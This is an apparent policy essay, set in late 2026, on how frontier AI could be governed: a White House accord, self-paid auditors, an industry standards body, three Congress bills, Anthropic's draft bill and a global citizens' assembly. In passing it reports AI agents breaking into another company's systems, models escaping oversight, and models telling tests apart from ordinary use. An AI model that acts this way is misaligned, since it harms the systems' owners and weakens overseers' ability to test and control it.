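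Unlike the Force, the FTC has statutory powers to demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its inquiry into AI's harms to consumers, disclosed at the end of September, covers several of the companies that signed the accord. A company that advertised outside audits but never commissioned them might be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could enforce part of the accord without a new law. California could do something similar if a company wrote the four layers into its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

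This route is slow because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. Consumer law is also poorly suited to dangers to people who never used the product. And Ferguson's two roles conflict, since he helps the companies carry out the accord while his agency investigates some of them. Nobody has shown that he has traded leniency for cooperation, but a supervisor with only one of those jobs would be easier to trust.

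### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Each company will hire and presumably pay its own auditor. The auditor's findings go to the company's board committee, and neither the accord nor the December timetable appears to give the government or the public a right to see them.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the account if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault would cost it $10 million over five years. If the auditor had a 10% chance of being caught for not reporting it, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting the better financial choice. Many auditors are honest anyway, because of professional pride or fear for their reputation, but the public shouldn't have to depend on that.

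The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the actual pollution was above it. For about half of 473 factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits would be harder to double-check, because two honest, competent teams might disagree about whether a model is safe, but random assignment and a central fund would still remove auditors' fear of losing a client.

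Meta's history shows what can happen without such protections. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled an FTC case over broken privacy promises and had to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC reviewed the two years to February 2017 and found the company's privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 the company paid a $5 billion penalty, and the new settlement let the FTC approve and remove the assessor.

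Financial audits go wrong too, despite much stricter rules. Linford (2026) reports in *Nvidia's sign-offs give way to evidence anyone can check* that Nvidia, one of the six signatories, told the SEC that neither its own nor PwC's sign-offs on its controls could be relied on. Those sign-offs were for investors and did not concern AI safety. Investors eventually found out because securities law required Nvidia to tell them, but the accord has no such requirement.

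After the Enron scandal, Congress made independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board under the SEC to inspect audit firms. The accord's board committees could take over hiring auditors now if the companies let them. Someone outside the companies should inspect the auditors, but nobody has that job yet.

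### From Hassabis's proposal to an unsupervised body

The planned standards body might do part of that job. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in an essay on 14 July. He modeled it on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under SEC oversight. The industry would pay for the new body and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

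Fortune (2026) reported that other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, quickly supported the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the aviation regulator, which would have the power from its first day to block a release.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Officials had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer, partly because the industry also lacked agreement, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026).

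Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since July and continued to do so. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had apparently not launched it by early December.

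Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that SAFA would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June, to run it. They have not made clear which other developers would have to join or how members would vote.

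The working group is also discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, which is now the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre. A well-funded private laboratory could probably do more tests than the centre can on $10 million a year. But if developers took their models to SAFA instead, government testers would lose the practice they need to judge whether anyone else's tests are good. It would be better if SAFA shared its methods and results with the government testers and they repeated some of the tests.

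### Whether the government has delegated anything

FINRA has delegated authority, which the SEC supervises under a statute, but neither the accord nor SAFA has this arrangement. No statute gives the Super Intelligence Force power over AI safety, so it has none to delegate. Trump's signature on the accord shows his approval of the companies' promises, much as governments endorsed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the companies are still acting on authority they gave themselves.

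*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton might let the leading companies set up a body to regulate themselves on safety and security. Official permission would give SAFA some prestige, but companies don't need permission to form an association, and Clayton could not make SAFA's rules binding on a developer that refused to join.

The difference matters most when someone breaks the rules. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading, whereas a developer that SAFA expelled could keep releasing models. The reported plan does not specify any enforcement powers, and the chemical industry's code suggests that the power to expel members would not be enough, since its managers had that power but had never used it. Expelling one of SAFA's three founding companies would be especially awkward because the other two would have to vote against a competitor,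 which could accuse them of trying to take its customers.

Expulsion from SAFA would hurt a company if insurers, banks or federal agencies dealt only with members. That would make the rules much more effective, but a private body could then shut a company out of a large part of the market with no public agency to hear an appeal. A private regulator needs more supervision as its penalties become more serious. The loss of government oversight also makes Hassabis's coordinated slowdown harder to carry out, since an agreement among competitors to slow down would raise the antitrust problems the companies already face.

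### Speed, expertise and later law

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that it is faster. If the companies keep their December promises, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Illinois's audit duties begin only in January 2028 and Congress has passed nothing. The companies' staff also understand the models best, so they can write tests relevant to current dangers and change them when a new model makes them obsolete, both of which a legislature would struggle to do.

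Voluntary rules can also help lawmakers write binding ones. After a year of audits, officials would know roughly what an audit costs, which tests find faults and where companies disagree. The accord's reference to future laws also helps, because the signatories have already conceded that legislation might be reasonable. If the six companies are doing what they promised, they would have to change little to comply with a law requiring it, and the law would also bind competitors that made no promises.

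These are good reasons to let the companies start, but they do not show that the companies should have the final say. Speed matters less after the first months, once there has been time to pass a law. Expertise in testing gives the companies no special claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. The argument about later law holds only if a voluntary scheme makes a law more likely, and it might make one less likely by letting politicians tell voters that somebody has already dealt with the problem. Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and he has resisted calls for new AI rules.

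Critics mainly complain that there is no supervisor. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The record of older industries mostly supports them. The nuclear operators' private inspection body worked fairly well when backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas the chemical companies' code did not make its members cut pollution faster. Like the nuclear body, SAFA has few members, who can watch one another closely, but like the chemical code, it has nobody to step in when members ignore it.

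### Rivals and open-model developers

The critics also worry that rules written by the largest companies will protect them from smaller competitors. Suppose that meeting SAFA's standards costs $20 million a year, mostly for testing and audits. This would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The founders could set that standard for honest safety reasons and still gain from it. A fair scheme could charge according to revenue, or apply the expensive tests only to models above a certain level of ability. Small companies should not be exempt altogether, because they can also build dangerous models.

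If SAFA required every member to be able to withdraw a model, no model with published weights could comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor and switch off most of their best models because they sell them as online services. Publishing weights is irreversible, which is a real safety argument for stricter rules, but the people making that argument would be competitors of the companies the rules restricted. Open-model developers ought to have votes on such a rule, and someone without a product to sell ought to have the deciding vote.

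An American court case shows why it matters who votes on a standard. In the 1980s a private association wrote the electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law with few changes. When it considered approving plastic conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers claimed to be worried about fire safety, and some may have been. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. Companies could sway votes on AI standards in the same way if Congress later copied SAFA's rules into law, and the losing companies would probably learn about it too late.

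Opening SAFA to rivals would still leave out the people the models endanger. After the Nasdaq scandal, the SEC forced FINRA's predecessor to give more seats to outsiders. SAFA could reserve seats from the start for independent scientists, consumer groups and operators of hospitals or power grids. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to let public interest groups see whatever the regulator sees would also help, although SAFA has no regulator yet.

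### Authority over the accord and SAFA

Six executives and President Trump decided on the accord's four layers. The executives had the authority to promise better checks on their own companies, because a company needs no public mandate to be more careful than the law requires. Trump could endorse those promises as part of his administration's policy. But whether the promises were enough is a judgement about acceptable risk, and neither he nor the executives could make it on the public's behalf. Three companies are designing SAFA, and their property rights give them no authority over developers that don't join.

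Almost nobody can enforce either arrangement. A signatory can ignore the accord, a new president can drop it, and a member could presumably leave SAFA. Courts have little to review because the accord imposes no legal duties. Congress could replace both arrangements with a statute, or keep them and add what they lack, such as an agency that approves SAFA's rules, assigns the auditors and reads their reports.

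If an audit misses a serious fault, the company may lose money and its auditor may lose a client. People harmed by the model could lose much more, and under the present terms they might never learn that an audit took place.

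## Proposed rules: three bills in Congress and a citizens' assembly

The White House accord gives no one outside the companies the power to enforce it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the government enforcement power over frontier developers, but none had become law. A separate proposal would have ordinary people from around the world, rather than companies or governments, decide the disputed question of how fast AI should advance.

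### How the three bills divide authority

The bills are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who sets the standards, who does the testing and whether a company needs permission to release a model.

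| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator decides which models to approve | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Forbidden until the government approves it | Allowed if the model meets the standards, but the commerce secretary can block it |
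| Pace of development | Self-improving AI counts as a catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no direct limit | No direct limit | The government can require limits |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put extra duties on the developers that had spent most on AI over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. An earlier draft would have overridden many more. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called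 the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the part that overrode state laws.

Trahan's November revision lets states go further than the federal rules, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The protection of state laws may be the reason he has not joined.

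Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may in effect decide for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere have no say in its laws. But a federal law that overrode the states and set no binding standards of its own would leave no American government setting a limit. California is already considering more rules, and in November it proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs.

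Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The tests would therefore cover unreleased research models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

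Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could presumably have claimed compensation after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but considers a workable liability standard the hardest part of such a law to write.

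The draft's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed the bill. A developer that releases a model every three months would release six in that time.

### Permission before release or a power to block

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would turn the White House's informal approval of new models into a formal licence. The FRONTIER Act would let a company go ahead unless officials stopped it. The difference matters most when officials are too busy to decide, because the company would have to wait under the MONITOR Act but could go ahead under the FRONTIER Act.

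Suppose five developers each finish four models a year, and the regulator has one team that needs 30 days to review each model. The team can review about 12 of the 20. A licensing law would make the other eight wait, so the queue would grow by eight every year. If the law only let officials block releases, those eight would go on sale before any official had examined them.

When a company plans to publish a model's weights, wrongly delaying the release is safer than wrongly allowing it, because nobody can take the weights back. If the model stays on the company's own computers, officials can still act after its release, so a power to block may be enough. Licensing would have an advantage over the present arrangement, because a company could challenge a written refusal in court. Challenging an official who never replied would be harder, so a licensing law needs a deadline for decisions.

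More testers would shorten the queue, but the bills differ on where they would come from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, endorsed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also make them more lenient, because a company that chooses its own verifier has a reason to pick one that rarely finds fault. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. That seems right for now, provided the government can hire the testers.

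### Who would control the pace

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's testing centre could make a company state and keep to limits on how fast its models improve or on the resources used to build them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which they think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

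Under this wording, a company would set its own written limit and the centre would enforce it. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, and it works only if officials can reject a limit that is too loose.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it applies to. Computing power is easy to count, but progress also depends on how efficient a developer's methods are. If a rule let a developer only double its computing power each year, but its methods became three times as efficient in that time, its progress would still be sixfold (2 × 3). Limiting abilities directly would avoid this problem, but the government would need reliable tests of what a model can do, and some models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use.

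### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

Anthropic has made two proposals, and the later one is much more demanding. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's SB 53. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court could then halt the model for 45 days.

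The word "imminent" could exclude most of the danger. In the earlier example, releasing a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. That death toll is 200 times the draft's minimum, but nobody would know of a particular attack about to happen, so a judge might well refuse to stop the release. The three sources of danger that Politico listed also don't include chemical weapons or AI that speeds up its own development.

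Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator might still fear losing the client.

The draft covers developers partly by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act based its higher tiers on AI spending, which seems a better measure of danger. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training before selling anything would fall below a revenue threshold, even if its model were as dangerous as Anthropic's.

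Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible, because if Congress listed the conditions for blocking a model, courts would probably be more sceptical of a president who blocked one for some other reason. That would protect companies from another order like the one against Fable 5, but it could also prevent the government from acting on a danger the list left out.

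An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had been making since June. In November, Dario Amodei went further and listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

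A fixed wait would slow AI development more as development sped up. If each generation took 120 days to build, a 60-day wait would make the cycle 50% longer. If automated research cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle three times as long. The idea therefore suits the danger Amodei has in mind. But a company might avoid the wait by claiming that its new model was not much stronger than the last one, so someone outside the company would have to judge that claim.

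### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had treated the accord as complete, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The worry resembles the one about SAFA, that large companies can afford to comply with rules that their smaller rivals cannot.

The main reply is that the plan would restrict Anthropic first, because a power to block risky training mostly affects companies with the strongest models. Small developers would not reach a "much stronger model" for some time. A bill can also exempt small companies from its most expensive duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done this by focusing on what a co-sponsor called a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Part of the problem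 would remain, since a growing company would eventually have to meet rules that its larger competitors had helped write.

Hashim's complaint about the October draft is almost the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic's business interests made the bill too weak, and he worries that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. Both complaints could in principle be true of the same company, if it supported costly paperwork for newcomers and generous limits for itself.

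Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that aimed to discourage AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October its donations had dried up, and groups favouring AI safety had become major funders as well.

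Nearly everyone with detailed knowledge has a stake in the outcome, so it makes more sense to judge each proposal by its terms and by who had a chance to change them. Amodei published his principles, so anyone could criticise them. Anthropic had been pitching the draft bill privately before Politico's sources leaked it, and private pitching is a worse way for a company to influence a law about its own products.

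### The coalition's demand for government standards

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

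According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were then discussing a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. The letter urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The SAFE AI Act best meets the demands in the coalition's letter, since it would provide government standards, government testers and a federal minimum. The MONITOR Act comes close. The revised FRONTIER Act would still let officials block a model, but it falls short of the coalition's most important demand because it has no binding federal standards.

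The coalition argues mainly that companies have broken the public's trust, citing models that escaped oversight and companies that were not fully open about it. That is a good reason for outside checks, but a weaker reason to stop companies from setting the standards, because a company could answer it by behaving better. The stronger reason is that even a perfectly honest company has no right to decide how much danger strangers should accept.

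### Slow laws, scarce experts and political misuse

Critics of public control can point to plenty of evidence that Congress is slow. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The three current bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help, but Trump could veto any bill it passes.

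Writing a bill can be much quicker. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the act's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a 269-page discussion draft into a formal bill. Legislation is delayed mostly by disagreement, and legislators would have less to disagree about if a law left technical details to an agency. For example, Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and let the agency change the tests every few months. The slowness of legislation is therefore a good reason to keep tests out of statutes, but it does little to justify letting companies choose how much risk is acceptable.

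Expertise is a more practical problem. Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, admits in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) to being "far from an expert". Legislators don't need to be experts to decide how much risk is acceptable, but their regulator needs people who can find faults that a company has missed or hidden. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as the testing centre has the staff to apply it.

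Suppose the government placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies, at $400,000 per person a year. This would cost $40 million a year, four times the testing centre's present budget but less than half of what Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. Congress could easily afford this or charge the developers for it. Finding 100 people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies they inspected could offer them much higher salaries.

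The danger of political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, especially after the Fable 5 shutdown. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary's emergency power would take effect long before most of the rules. For up to 18 months, the department that shut down Fable 5 would have few published standards to guide or restrain its decisions to halt a model.

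The sponsors say the power is only for a "serious and immediate danger" and promise due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These limits would improve on the June order. The Atlantic Council's proposed written finding and 30-day expiry would strengthen them, as would a regulator whose head the president could not easily dismiss. But political misuse is more a reason to limit public power carefully than to withhold it, because the administration has already used that power without any of these bills.

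### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

An American law would still leave out foreigners and do little to reassure China. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, therefore propose a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. They describe two connected races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

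Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather share the stag. A hunter settles for a hare only after losing confidence in the others, so the group needs reassurance more than punishment.

Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it loses 4 and its rival gains 6. A developer that puts the chance of its rival slowing down at *p* can expect:

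- **From slowing down:** 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*)
- **From racing:** 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Slowing down is better when *p* is above 0.6, so inspections that made each developer 80% sure that the other would slow down would be enough. But if racing ahead of a slower rival were worth 12 instead of 6, a developer would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Reassurance would then not be enough, and someone would have to force both to comply. The same was true in the earlier example of four developers, where a developer gained by cheating.

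The value of a lead determines which kind the real race resembles. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. An executive or president who is confident of controlling the most advanced AI may disagree, and inspecting a rival would not change that.

They argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification. But when companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government even less. An assembly could set those thresholds instead. For example, it might decide what evidence of safety a developer needs before training a much stronger model.

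### How a global assembly might work

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, then adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland used such an assembly, with 99 citizens, to consider its ban on abortion. In 2017 the assembly recommended ending the ban, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

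A worldwide citizens' assembly also has a precedent in the Global Assembly of 2021. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups there helped recruit the 100 members. The members discussed the climate crisis online and presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate summit.

An AI assembly with 100 seats allotted by world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. People in different countries might trust it because no government or company would have picked its members, and no member would be seeking re-election or selling a model. It would also be the closest thing yet to Goodin's idea of giving a say to everyone a decision affects.

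Washington would find the assembly hard to accept because it would let 96 foreigners and four Americans set the pace for companies based in the United States. American officials might also doubt that the Chinese members could safely disagree with their own government. The people who chose the experts and wrote the questions would have much influence, so all sides would have to trust them.

An assembly's vote also depends on who happens to be selected. Support for a given view in a random group of 100 can easily differ by ten percentage points from support in the whole population, so a vote of 55 to 45 might have gone the other way with different members. Discussion does not remove this error, even when it changes people's minds for good reasons. The organisers could require a large majority or hold several assemblies and compare the results.

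The assembly's greatest weakness would be its lack of authority, since it could not fine a developer or switch off a model. On Erman and Furendal's account, choosing members by lottery would not make them democratic agents, because nobody would have authorised them to decide for everyone else. Ireland's parliament set up the Irish assembly, and a referendum gave its proposal legal force. The world has no parliament or referendum that could do the same.

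Governments can also ignore an assembly they created. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but rejected some and weakened others. An AI assembly could gain authority if governments agreed by treaty to follow its thresholds. Congress could take the more modest step of requiring its regulator to consider the assembly's recommendations and explain any refusal. Companies could promise to follow the assembly without waiting for either step, but they could withdraw that promise as easily as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause.

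### What became of the companies' own consultations

Companies have already asked the public about much narrower questions. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for people to help decide how AI should behave. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and changed parts of the document that describes how its models should answer. Meta worked with Stanford University in 2023 on a forum in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed chatbots.

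Anthropic trained an experimental model using the rules proposed by the 1,000 Americans it had consulted. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle on respect for disability rights from that research. The other public rules did not replace the ones Anthropic had written.

These projects had some effect on how chatbots talk, but none let the public decide whether to release a model or how fast to train the next one. An assembly on the pace of AI would need to be independent of the companies because its answer could cost them billions of dollars.

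### What opinion polls can authorise

Polls reach people much faster than an assembly can. Hashim and colleagues, in their account of the bills, mention a poll for the AI newsletter Transformer in which voters said they wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That is consistent with the polls Austin cites, in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause and 86% supported independent safety standards.

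Those figures are strong evidence of concern, but the wording of the questions may have affected them. The question about a pause covered data centre construction as well as AI development, so someone who wanted faster AI but no data centre next door might have said yes. It also mentioned that a pause would give time to put safeguards in place, and a version that mentioned delayed medicines instead might have produced a lower figure. In a random sample of 1,000 people, chance usually moves a result by no more than about three points, and wording can easily have a larger effect.

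Polls can still show when officials are wrong about what the public wants. They also give legislators a reason to act and make it harder for a company to claim that the public has accepted its limits.

But a poll cannot authorise a slowdown or a release. People who tell a pollster they want slower progress have not said how long the slowdown should last, what they would give up for it or which official should enforce it. They are also not responsible for the result. Members of Congress who vote for one of the three bills would have to answer those questions in public, and voters could remove them if they got the answers wrong.
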